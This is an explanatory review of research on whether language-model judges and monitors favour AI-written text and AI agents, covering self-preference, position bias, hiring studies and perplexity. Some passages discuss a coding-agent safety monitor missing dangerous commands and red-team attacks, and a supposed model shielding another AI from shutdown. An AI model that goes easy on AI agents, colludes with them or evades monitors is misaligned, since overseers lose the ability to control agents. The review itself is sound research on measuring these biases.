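# Do Language Models Favour AI? Evidence from Their Judgments of AI-Written Work and AI Agents

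## Model judges and what would count as favouring AI

Language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. Developers also use them to assess answers, documents and the actions of other software. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, or an "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). A judge scores one or more pieces of work, ranks them or chooses between them. A monitor is a model that reviews another system's actions and approves or flags them. Much of what judges and monitors now assess comes from other language models, which raises the question of whether they treat it as they would the same work or actions from a person.

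Model judges first became popular for grading chatbots, because open-ended questions have no answer key and human graders are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases where both named a winner, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) calls the method "the dominant evaluation paradigm".

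Judges also supply the rewards used to train new models. In the usual procedure, described in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), developers write a rubric of explicit quality criteria, a judge assesses an answer on each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one score. Training then pushes the model toward answers that score higher, so any quirks the judge has can enter the new model. *Judging the Judges* found that the choice of judge changed the trained model even when the rubric stayed the same. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against ordinary judges, which do not reason at length before scoring, earned ever higher marks from those judges while their marks from a separate, gold-standard judge began to fall.

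Models also screen options, such as which product to recommend or which paper to include in a literature review, and they review agents. An agent is a model that acts, for instance by running commands on a computer. By default, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to have to approve such commands, and they approved 97% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" behind such habits, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that since 14 August 2026 new sessions on several paid plans have started with a monitor reviewing actions instead of the user. The monitor checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

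### Pairs, scores and the order of the items

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In absolute scoring, it reads one answer and gives it a number. Zheng and colleagues note that pairwise grading scales poorly, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, while absolute scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. A monitor's verdict amounts to an absolute score with two values, approve or block.

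Pairwise judging has a well-known position bias, which is a tendency to pick an item because it comes first (or, in some models, second). To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each question, so that they would be similar in quality, and showed every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases when the order changed, and Llama 2, a small open model, in 89%.

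Those models are old, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found the same defect, to widely varying degrees, in judges that handle images as well as text. Absolute scoring doesn't avoid the problem either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that judges leaned toward score options at particular places in the rubric's list.

The standard precaution is to show each pair in both orders. Some researchers then average the two results. Others count a win only when the judge picks the same item both times, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does with its GPT-5.1 judge. Averaging keeps position from favouring either author, but it pulls the measured preference toward 50%, because a judge that always takes the first item will pick the AI text exactly half the time. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had models choose between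 products, papers and films from human-written or model-written descriptions. They give the example of a judge that picks the first item 80% of the time and, in the remaining 20%, picks the model's text nine times in ten. Its measured preference for the model's text is 58%, although it prefers that text 90% of the time when content decides. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed their data and found that order alone decided 40% of the items in the median run among those whose records allowed a check.

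### Five claims under one name

Researchers have suspected model judges of favouritism since the method was introduced. Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology to describe the possibility that a judge favours its own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human graders did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some models other than themselves. Because the data were limited and the differences small, Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether the bias existed. Later work, including *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), mostly calls it "self-preference".

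The 2023 figures are out of date, but their ambiguity still matters. They could mean that GPT-4 favours GPT-4 or that it favours language models in general, which are different findings. People confuse at least five claims of this sort. Suppose a company has a model read application letters.

A model judge might prefer model-written text, meaning that it chooses letters by any language model over letters by people more often than a stated baseline. The baseline is usually the choices of human readers who see the same pairs without being told who wrote them.

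Self-preference is the narrower claim that a judge rates its own letters above those of other models or people by more than their quality warrants. A test that compares one model's letters with human ones cannot isolate self-preference, since the judge may favour all model-written text equally. A better test has several models both write and judge the letters, so that researchers can subtract each text's general appeal to the judges and measure any extra preference a model shows for its own. Żatuchin applied this method to Laurito's data. The five models all favoured model-written text, but their extra preference for their own was only about two percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

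A label effect is the change in a verdict when only the stated author changes. To measure it, the company could have its judge score the same letter twice, once labelled as the applicant's work and once as an AI's, and take the difference. Scoring the letter a third time with no label would show whether one label raised the score or the other lowered it.

Leniency means approving, excusing or scoring one author or actor more generously than the same standard would allow for another. It matters most where an AI has misbehaved. For example, an AI assistant that adds an invented degree to a letter should be compared with a human assistant who does the same thing with the same instructions and knowledge, and causes the same harm. If any of these differ, a judge may be applying the same standard correctly when it gives the AI a milder verdict.

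Finally, in-group preference means treating AI agents better because they are AI. In-group favouritism is psychologists' term for people's habit of siding with their own group. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in many of the 77 language models they tested with prompts such as "We are…". Their work concerned human social groups, so it does not show that models treat AI as a group of their own. To show that, researchers must compare how a model treats an AI agent and a human in the same position. If a model shields another AI agent from being switched off, they also need to check whether it protects a human colleague about to lose a job, because a model that protects both is partial to colleagues in general rather than to AI.

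The word "favour" here describes a pattern in a model's verdicts, and none of these claims requires the model to have a motive. Panickssery and colleagues say explicitly that they use "self" only in an empirical sense, and that a model can prefer text it produced without recognising it as its own.

### The quality confound and the excess over a reference

If the judge picks the model-written letter in most pairs, those letters may be better. The possibility that a judge prefers a text for its merits, and not because of who wrote it, is the quality confound. Experiments can't easily rule this out because, as Zheng and colleagues observed, it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

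A model judge's preference for its own answers can reflect bias as well as the quality of the answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, mostly because those answers were right. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger models also favoured them more often than weaker models did, particularly on a set of mathematics problems and a set of general-knowledge questions.

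The way to separate them is to subtract what a fair reader would have done:

excess = (share of AI picks when the AI item comes first + share when it comes second) ÷ 2 − reference share

The reference share is how often human raters pick the AI item, or how often the AI item is the correct one. For absolute scores, the equivalent measure is the judge's gap between the average marks of AI and human work, minus the same gap in the reference.

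Suppose a model judge sees 100 pairs of letters, each with one by an AI and one by a person. It picks the AI letter in 85 pairs when that letter comes first and in 71 when it comes second, for an average of 78. Human raters pick the AI letter in 60 of the same pairs. The judge's excess preference for AI is 18 points, the difference between 78 and 60. Measuring from a coin toss would give 28 points, but that would ignore that the human raters also found most of the AI letters better. Because 100 pairs is a small sample, the 18 points has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, if the two sets of choices are treated as independent.

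Subtracting the human rate from the judge's rate can be misleading when the judge has position bias. The human raters in Laurito and colleagues' study chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 36% of the time. A judge that always picked the first item would choose GPT-4's descriptions 50% of the time across both orders, 14 points above the human rate, even if it had no preference for AI writing. If the human rate were well above 50%, the same habit would hide a real preference. It therefore helps to look separately at the pairs that a judge decides the same way in both orders.

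Where correct answers exist, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge's bias as the rate at which it votes for its own answer minus the rate at which its answer is the better one. The paper expresses this difference as "unearned credit" (votes for its own answer when the other was better) minus "unrecognized merit" (votes withheld from its own answer when that answer was better). The two can cancel, so a judge with a net bias of zero may still often vote for its own answer when the other is better.

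### Human raters as a yardstick

Most tasks of interest have no answer key, so researchers use human judgments as the reference, but people disagree. The experts in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed with each other 81% of the time when only votes that named a winner are counted, and 63% when ties are included. When experts who had disagreed with GPT-4 read its reasoning, they called it sensible in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%, so it is not obvious whether the expert's or GPT-4's judgment should be the reference in such cases.

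It also matters who the raters are. Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025) analysed 36,400 safety ratings of AI conversations in *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment* and reported detection rates of 39.1% for Asian moderators and 28.7% for White moderators. Laurito and colleagues based their human baseline on 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, and describe it as preliminary.

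Even with more raters, an excess over the human rate would show that the judge and humans differ, but not which of them is wrong. If people dislike the polish of model prose, subtracting the human rate from the judge's counts their dislike as the judge's bias. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in the preprint *AI-AI Bias*, conceded that models might be "superhuman" shoppers who notice real signs of quality that people miss, though they thought bias more likely. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) say the field has adopted several assumptions without enough scrutiny, including that model judges can stand in for human judgment.

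Human decisions can be the wrong standard for judging whether a monitor favours AI agents. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Compared with the human approval rate, the monitor would seem severe toward AI agents, but it should have blocked every one of those commands and it let 116 through. This was a company's test of its own product, in an artificial setting.

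### Missing a fault and excusing it

Each of those 116 is a false approval, meaning that a monitor or judge passed a harmful or wrong item as acceptable. The judge may have missed the fault, or it may have detected the fault and passed the item anyway. The verdict is the same in both cases, but only the second is a lowered standard.

In an early example of a judge failing to detect errors, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. In one elementary problem, it could find the solution when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the grading prompt misled it. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem alone first and included its solution in the grading prompt, the failures dropped to 3 of 20. This suggests that GPT-4 had missed the errors rather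 than noticed and excused them.

Roytburg and colleagues offer a more general check. They take questions that the judge got wrong, replace its answer with an equally wrong one from another model, and test whether the judge votes for that answer just as often. If it does, its votes reflect uncertainty on hard questions rather than who wrote the answer. They attribute most, but not all, of the self-preference in four earlier experimental designs to this uncertainty.

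A monitor may approve a dangerous action because it fails to detect the danger or because it is more lenient towards AI agents, and these problems need different fixes. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that Claude Code's monitor missed, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more information about the environment it was protecting. The monitor's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. More information would do much less to correct leniency towards AI agents. Testing for that leniency requires showing the monitor the same dangerous actions under a human's name and comparing the two rates of false approval.

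## Blind choices between human-written and model-written text

Much of the evidence that models favour AI comes from blind comparisons, in which a model chooses between a human-written and a model-written text and neither carries an author's name. Laurito and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in the journal *PNAS* in July 2025. They borrowed the design from research on hiring discrimination, in particular from economists who sent Swedish employers identical applications under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names, so that only the name could explain a difference in the replies. Laurito and colleagues left out names, so their models had to choose based on the text alone.

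### The AI–AI bias experiment

The researchers collected 109 product descriptions from an e-commerce site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models each wrote their own version of every text. Two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and anyone can download the other three (Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B). The same five models then chose between the human-written and model-written versions.

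The writing models received different amounts of source material for the products, papers and films. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the writing model received only that list and the title. For the papers, it received the full text without the abstract and had to keep to a word limit, because the models otherwise wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the human ones. For the films, it received only the title and year and had to supply the plot from memory. The two film summaries could therefore differ in content as well as style, which makes the film comparison the least controlled of the three.

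The model had to choose an item, not judge which text was better written. In the product prompt, printed in their 2024 preprint, Laurito and colleagues told the model that a client wanted a decision and that it had to choose one product even if the options were very similar. For the papers, the model had to decide which of two to include in a literature review with room for only one. Because both texts in a pair described the same item, a model judging only the item would have no reason to prefer either.

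The researchers averaged the results over both orders, but position strongly influenced some of the models. Llama chose the first-listed product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 chose the first-listed film equally often. In Żatuchin's reanalysis of 27 runs with recorded positions, the model chose the first item 11% of the time in one run and 92% in another. Excluding items where the choice depended on order changed the share of choices for model text by 14.5 percentage points on average, and by 42 in the most extreme run. Averaging in these order-dependent choices weakens the measured preference, so the published rates probably understate the preferences of the models most influenced by position.

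### How often people and models chose the model's version

The research assistants who supplied the human baseline compared human-written texts only with texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives the share of choices that went to the model-written version.

| Writer and item | Human raters | Models | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 36% | 89% | +53 |
| GPT-4, papers | 61% | 78% | +17 |
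| GPT-4, films | 58% | 70% | +12 |
| GPT-3.5, products | 29% | 66% | +37 |
| GPT-3.5, papers | 49% | 60% | +11 |
| GPT-3.5, films | 57% | 56% | −1 |

People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and both models' film summaries to the human-written ones. The models favoured the same texts, mostly more strongly than people did. People and models clearly disagreed only on products.

Even there, the gap partly reflects the human raters. Both descriptions were of the same product, so a human or model with no preference would choose each half the time. Relative to that even split, 14 of the 53 points come from the raters' preference for human-written descriptions and 39 from the models' preference for GPT-4's.

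All five models preferred the model-written product descriptions, choosing GPT-4's between 77% and 95% of the time and GPT-3.5's between 55% and 76%. The preprint used an older set of models. The one very small model among them, Qwen1.5-4B, chose GPT-4's descriptions only 53% of the time, while two larger models from the same family chose them 84% and 83% of the time.

Sales talk could explain this preference. The researchers noticed in early trials that models tended to oversell the products, so in the preprint they also tested a writing prompt that did not ask for a description attractive to buyers. Most of the judges' choices changed little. GPT-4 chose its own descriptions 87% of the time instead of 88%, but Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4's descriptions 79% of the time, down from 89%.

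The human baseline is weaker than the table suggests, partly because there were so few raters and partly because the researchers handled undecided answers inconsistently. In the preprint, they counted human answers of "no preference" in the total, which lowers the model's share, but left out cases in which a model made no clear choice. Of 279 human judgments on GPT-4's abstracts, 167 favoured the model, 88 the human author and 24 neither. The preprint reports this as 60%, but it would be 65% without the undecided answers. A correction of about five points would hardly matter for products, but it would remove almost a third of the 17-point gap on papers.

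### Tests on other tasks and newer models

The five models are now obsolete, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the experiment on current ones. Later studies cover similar questions about other kinds of writing, and their results differ.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) tested language models as peer reviewers. When they compared a model-written paper with a human-written one on the same topic, they preferred the model-written paper in 66% of cases and the human-written paper in 26%. They accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. These rates are not adjusted for paper quality, so they could reflect better model-written papers as well as favouritism.

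*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared 60 papers written with a model's help to 480 written without it, all submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. It found that fully model-generated reviews did not rate the model-assisted papers more favourably. But the model reviewers gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. Scores that barely separate good papers from bad ones will probably not reveal a preference for model-written prose either. The model-assisted papers also had human authors, who may have used a model only for editing.

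In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models split their choices almost evenly between human and AI literary passages when no author was named, but favoured the human passages once labels identified the AI ones.

A comparison without names may also no longer be blind. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that the leading models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. A current model might therefore react to whether the author is a person or an AI even when no author is named. Laurito and colleagues neither assumed nor tested such recognition. Researchers have run separate experiments on whether it causes models to favour their own work.

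### The exchange in PNAS

In September 2025, *PNAS* printed a letter about the experiment, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), and a reply. Yu objected that the models might be responding to surface features of style, so calling the result discrimination by identity goes too far. Yu added that human texts, especially amateur ones, may be less polished than model texts with the same information, and suggested including human texts by expert writers. Finally, Yu argued that if developers train models to imitate effective communication, a preference for model prose may reflect efficiency rather than prejudice. It would then be unclear whether to correct the models or to give more people access to them.

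*Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) argues that the human-written texts were typically the work of experts. The product descriptions came from a real shopping site, and sellers often hire professional writers. The abstracts came from real papers, and academics put great effort into their abstracts. This is plausible in general, but the reply gives no evidence about the 109 descriptions in the experiment, and even experts can write poor descriptions and abstracts.

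Kulveit and colleagues' better argument relied on the human baseline. They had compared the models with people because model prose might simply be more effective. If it were more effective for everyone, people would have chosen it as often as the models did. Models might instead be better than people at writing for other models, but they replied that this is the risk they set out to study. They agreed that the baseline needs more raters from more varied backgrounds.

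They concede that the models may be reacting to typical features of AI prose rather than to the writer's identity. This would be a halo effect, in which one appealing quality improves the judgment of everything else. They still consider it a fault, because the style of an advertisement is poor evidence about the product.

This argument holds better for products than for papers. A seller can hire anyone to write a description, but the people who write a paper normally write its abstract too, so a clear abstract is some evidence of a clear paper. The 2024 preprint made the same point and called the result on papers inconclusive. The *PNAS* article instead counts the higher rate among models as evidence of bias on papers too.

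A preference for model-written prose would make two worrying outcomes more likely, whatever its cause. If companies use models to sort through applications and offers, people may have to pay for a good model to write theirs, which Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". They also describe a more speculative future in which AI agents trade on their own behalf and come to deal mainly with one another.

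### A shared taste or a taste for one's own

The preprint's title says that models "favor their own generated content", which could mean each model's own text or model text in general. To separate the two, Żatuchin's reanalysis starts from a table with a row for each writer and a column for each chooser. Each cell gives the share of choices that went to the model's text over the human one. Suppose model A chooses its own texts 80% of the time and model B's texts 60% of the time, so it seems to favour itself. If model B chooses A's texts 70% of the time and its own 50% of the time, then both models choose A's texts more often than B's by the same margin, and A chooses model text somewhat more often than B does, whichever model wrote it. The two cells in which a model judges its own text average 65%, as do the other two, so neither model has an extra preference for its own work.

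The full model for five writers and five choosers is:

share = overall average + writer's appeal + chooser's leaning toward model text + own-model premium + noise

The own-model premium applies only when the same model wrote the text and made the choice. In a complete table of writers and choosers, it equals the average of the same-model cells minus the average of all the others. Żatuchin rebuilt three such tables, one for each kind of item, from 21,828 recorded choices, and every cell matched the published figure.

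On products, the models chose their own text over the human text 78.8% of the time and other models' text over it 77.5% of the time, a premium of 1.3 points for their own. The premium was −1.0 points on papers, 5.4 on films and 1.9 for all three combined, and the combined figure had a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To see how easily chance could produce the combined premium, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave a combined premium at least as large.

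With all three tables combined, the test had a 97% chance of detecting a true premium of five points and an 80% chance of detecting one of 3.4 points. For the films alone, the premium had to be 8.5 points for an 80% chance of detection, because the results were so noisy. The data therefore make a large own-model premium unlikely for these five models but cannot distinguish a premium of two points from none. By comparison, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

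Treating each choice in the same data as independent evidence leads to the opposite conclusion, a highly significant premium driven by the films. But the results for a given writer and chooser varied more from run to run than they would if the choices were independent. GPT-3.5, for instance, chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time in three runs, while the number of invalid answers rose from 22 to 142. More trials do little to fix this. Żatuchin estimates that a study of eight models with 200 trials per cell would detect a five-point premium about as well as a study of five models with 3,000.

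Żatuchin's method gives a different result when applied to an older table from Tan and colleagues (2024), with an own-model premium of about 15 points. In that study, four models answered questions from two passages, one retrieved from a search and one written by a model. But a model that writes a passage to answer a question puts its own beliefs into it, so it may simply be agreeing with itself when it reads the passage later. This problem doesn't arise when a model compares two descriptions of the same product.

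Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question of a shared taste is relevant to its business. The counts are public, so others can check the calculation.

### Résumés and the simulated shortlist

A preference for model prose could do the most obvious harm in hiring, and a study of hiring reports much larger effects. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models screen real résumés. The October 2025 conference version gives self-preference rates of 68% to 92%, while a longer 2026 version gives 67% to 82%. The figures below come from the 2026 version.

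The researchers used 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models came into wide use. Each of nine models read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. It then saw only its own summary and the applicant's, in random order, and had to pick the stronger candidate.

The percentages in this study are gaps between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the applicant's. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a self-preference of 82%, chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the applicant's about 9%. Eight of the nine models, all but the smallest, LLaMA 3.2 1B, preferred their own summaries, with raw gaps of 26 to 98 points.

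Xu and colleagues then adjusted for quality with a regression that controlled for length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. The gaps were still 67 to 82 points for the larger models, and 28 and 12 points for two smaller ones. The researchers also adjusted for quality by paying 18 people to compare summaries without knowing their source. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries over the applicants', even when the human raters thought the applicant's was better.

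In one of the study's examples, the human and model summaries describe the same person but don't contain the same information, which is a problem for the main comparison. The applicant's summary states the kind of job wanted and lists some general strengths. Several of the model versions mention a degree, fluency in English and Twi, and good customer-satisfaction ratings, all taken from elsewhere in the résumé. The judge saw only the summaries, so the applicant looked better qualified in those versions.

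A second version of the experiment deals with this by instructing the models to polish the applicant's summary without adding or removing anything. The preference shrank but remained large. By the study's formula, GPT-4o's adjusted gap fell from 82 to 49 points, and the gaps for the other large models ranged from 47 to 69. These are better estimates of the effect of wording, provided the models followed the instruction.

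The study's evidence that models prefer their own work to other models' work is more mixed than its title suggests. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 28 points and to LLaMA's by 69. GPT-4o preferred its own to LLaMA's by 45 points, but preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own by 39. LLaMA had almost no preference in either comparison. After the regression controls, DeepSeek-V3 still preferred its own summaries by 12 to 15.5 points, and GPT-4o still preferred DeepSeek-V3's. With human ratings as the measure of quality, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's, although the samples were small and the margins of error wide.

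The results of the polishing experiment look even more like the shared taste Żatuchin describes. After the controls, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA both preferred their own revisions to GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o also preferred both models' revisions to its own.

To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated a shortlist. They drew five candidates from one of 24 occupations and entered each candidate twice, once with the applicant's own summary and once with the judge's version. The judge picked four of the ten entries. They repeated this 30 times for each occupation with each of the three judges. Candidates with the judge's version were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting and narrowest in fields such as agriculture and car repair.

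It is unclear how many places the 60% figure represents. If it is a ratio, the model-written entries took about 2.5 of the four places. But elsewhere in the study Xu and colleagues describe a 98-point gap in selection rates as "98% more likely", so the 60% may also be a gap in percentage points, which would mean 3.5 places. The simulation also used the main set of summaries, in which the model's version could include extra qualifications, so it probably overstates what an applicant would gain from better wording alone.

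### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the preference. In the first, they told the judge to focus only on the quality of the content and not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, they added two small models, LLaMA 3.2 1B and 3B, and let the majority decide. The table shows the gap in favour of the judge's own summaries over human ones, after the quality controls.

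| Judge | Before | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

Xu and colleagues think the instruction had an effect because judges had been responding to cues about who wrote the text. They may be right, but the instruction also told judges to concentrate on content, which could make polished wording less influential even for a judge that had not been responding to those cues. Testing the two parts of the instruction separately would show which one matters.

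The majority vote looks more effective, but it may work largely by adding noise. The small models had little or no preference for their own summaries, perhaps because they could hardly tell good summaries from bad. If both of them voted at random, the panel's choice would match the large judge's 75% of the time, and the panel's preference would be half as strong as the judge's. If both always chose the first summary, the preference would vanish. In either case, the ability to spot the better candidate would fall by the same proportion. Before adopting such a panel, an employer would want to know whether it still picks a clearly stronger applicant.

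### Whether the controls justify the word "bias"

These studies infer bias from any preference that remains after they control for length, style and quality. Length is the easiest to control for, but doing so does the least to rule out other explanations, because two 50-word summaries can contain very different amounts of information.

The bias of 67 to 82 points that remains in the hiring study after controlling for style could be an underestimate or an overestimate. If models prefer model text because of its smooth, confident tone, a regression that adjusts for tone removes part of the bias it should measure. It also counts as bias the effect of anything the researchers didn't measure, such as an extra qualification in the summary. The polishing experiment is more convincing because it holds the content fixed before the judge sees the texts, rather than adjusting for it afterwards.

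Human ratings avoid this problem but depend on who the raters are. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared trained writers with three models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from prompts alone, expert judges preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time, while lay judges preferred the AI writing. A model judge that chose each equally often would favour AI by about 33 percentage points relative to the experts, but would be biased against AI relative to the lay judges. After the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works, the experts also preferred the AI writing, 62% of the time.

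In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of the choices made by readers of scientific abstracts went to human abstracts that a model had edited, and only 27% to 28% each to abstracts written entirely by a person or by a model. One participant thought a human-written abstract seemed to be the work of a non-English speaker or an AI. Laurito and colleagues suggest that models may mark human texts down for signs of the writer's class, race or nationality, which model prose lacks. If so, a preference for model text would partly reflect existing prejudice, and it would hurt some human writers far more than others.

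Even without a human baseline, the product experiment and the polished résumés are evidence that wording often determines which of two descriptions of the same thing these models choose. When the task is to choose a product, this is a defect that can fairly be called bias. The results on papers and films are weaker support, because a good abstract can indicate a good paper and the film summaries may differ in content. None of the experiments shows that the models preferred these texts because an AI had written them.

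These studies also don't show how much worse the preference makes a model's choices, because in most of them both options were the same item and neither choice was a mistake. A more informative test would use the model's prose to describe the worse product or the weaker applicant, to measure how large a difference in merit the wording can outweigh. A second round would describe the same options in the better prose of a skilled human writer, to see whether good human writing outweighs that difference just as easily.

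## Judges scoring their own outputs

In Żatuchin's reanalysis, models shared a preference for model-written text but had little or no extra preference for their own. Studies in which judges score their own answers often report much larger effects, but researchers disagree about the cause. A judge may recognise its own text and favour it, favour any text that resembles what it would have written, or misjudge answers to questions it could not answer itself. These experiments show the judge its answer anonymously. If it had just written the answer in the same conversation, self-attribution bias could also play a part.

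### Recognising one's own text

Panickssery and colleagues asked whether models prefer their own outputs because they recognise them. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also supplied human-written summaries. Each model then compared one of its own summaries with one by another model or a person. It had to choose the better summary in one task and identify its own in the other. The researchers took the probability that the model assigned to its own summary and averaged it over both orders of presentation. This average was the model's self-preference score in the first task and its self-recognition score in the second.

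GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while Llama 2 could distinguish its own only from human-written ones. All three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was human-written. The results were weaker when a model judged one summary at a time. Only GPT-4 could then tell authors apart to any useful degree, although it usually answered that it had not written a summary even when it had. Llama 2 gave similar scores to every author's summaries.

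The researchers then changed how well the models recognised their own text. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries labelled with the correct author. After training on 500 articles, both models identified their own summaries more than 90% of the time on articles they had not seen. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition across the different versions of the models. The effect was the same when models were trained on one collection of articles and tested on the other.

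This correlation could be a side effect of fine-tuning, so Panickssery and colleagues also trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length, vowel count or readability of two summaries. They trained others to answer at random or to always give the same answer. All of these controls fell on the same trend line, which the researchers take as evidence that the correlation does not depend on the training task.

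The controls also don't rule out a common cause. Fine-tuning on recognition made GPT-3.5 more confident in its pairwise choices, and the recognition and preference scores both measure confidence. If a model already leans slightly toward its own summaries in both tasks, becoming more confident in general would raise both scores, even if recognition had no effect on preference.

Quality might also affect recognition, if a model guesses that the better summary is its own. The researchers checked whether judges preferred the fine-tuned models' summaries to those of the original models. The average preference for the fine-tuned models' summaries was 0.46, slightly below an even split, excluding training runs that ruined a model's writing. Fine-tuning therefore had not raised self-preference by improving the summaries. Some of the original models may still have used quality as a clue to identify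 their own work.

Results for individual pairs are mixed too. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's confidence that an XSUM summary was its own correlated with its preference for that summary at 0.41 (on a scale from −1 to 1). Fine-tuning on 500 XSUM articles raised the correlation to 0.74. The same training lowered Llama 2's correlation from 0.73 to 0.58.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that self-recognition causes self-preference. To prove it, researchers would have to change how well a judge recognises its own writing without changing its confidence or stylistic preferences, and fine-tuning cannot guarantee that.

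### Favouring predictable text

A judge may instead favour its own text simply because it finds the wording familiar. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured familiarity by perplexity, which is a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a given language model. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

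perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one half, the text's perplexity is 2, and if the probability is one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Models write by choosing tokens to which they assign high probability, so their own text usually has low perplexity for them.

Wataoka and colleagues used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. They first measured the self-preference of eight models by comparing the models' verdicts with the human votes. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5%. When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 agreed in only 118 of 278 cases, or about 42%. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest of any model.

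That measure can make a perfect judge look biased if its own answers are usually better. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 95% of pairs, and voters pick the worse answer 10% of the time. They will then vote against GPT-4 in 14% of pairs, and about two thirds of those votes will be mistaken. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 32% of the votes against it, for a bias score of 0.67. The real voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of cases, so this problem could account for much of GPT-4's bias score.

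The perplexity test avoids this by comparing how a judge treats its own answers with how it treats other models' answers. The researchers sorted pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and calculated how often the judge picked each one. Most of the six models they could test favoured low-perplexity answers, and four did so more strongly than the human voters. When the difference in perplexity was the same, four of the six picked their own answers about as often as other models' answers. This suggests that the preference came from familiarity rather than authorship.

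However, the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they could not test the explanation on the model with the largest bias. They added newer Llama models and found that perplexity also affected these models' judgments more than people's. But the data contained no human votes on the newer models' own answers, so this result does not show whether those models favour their own work.

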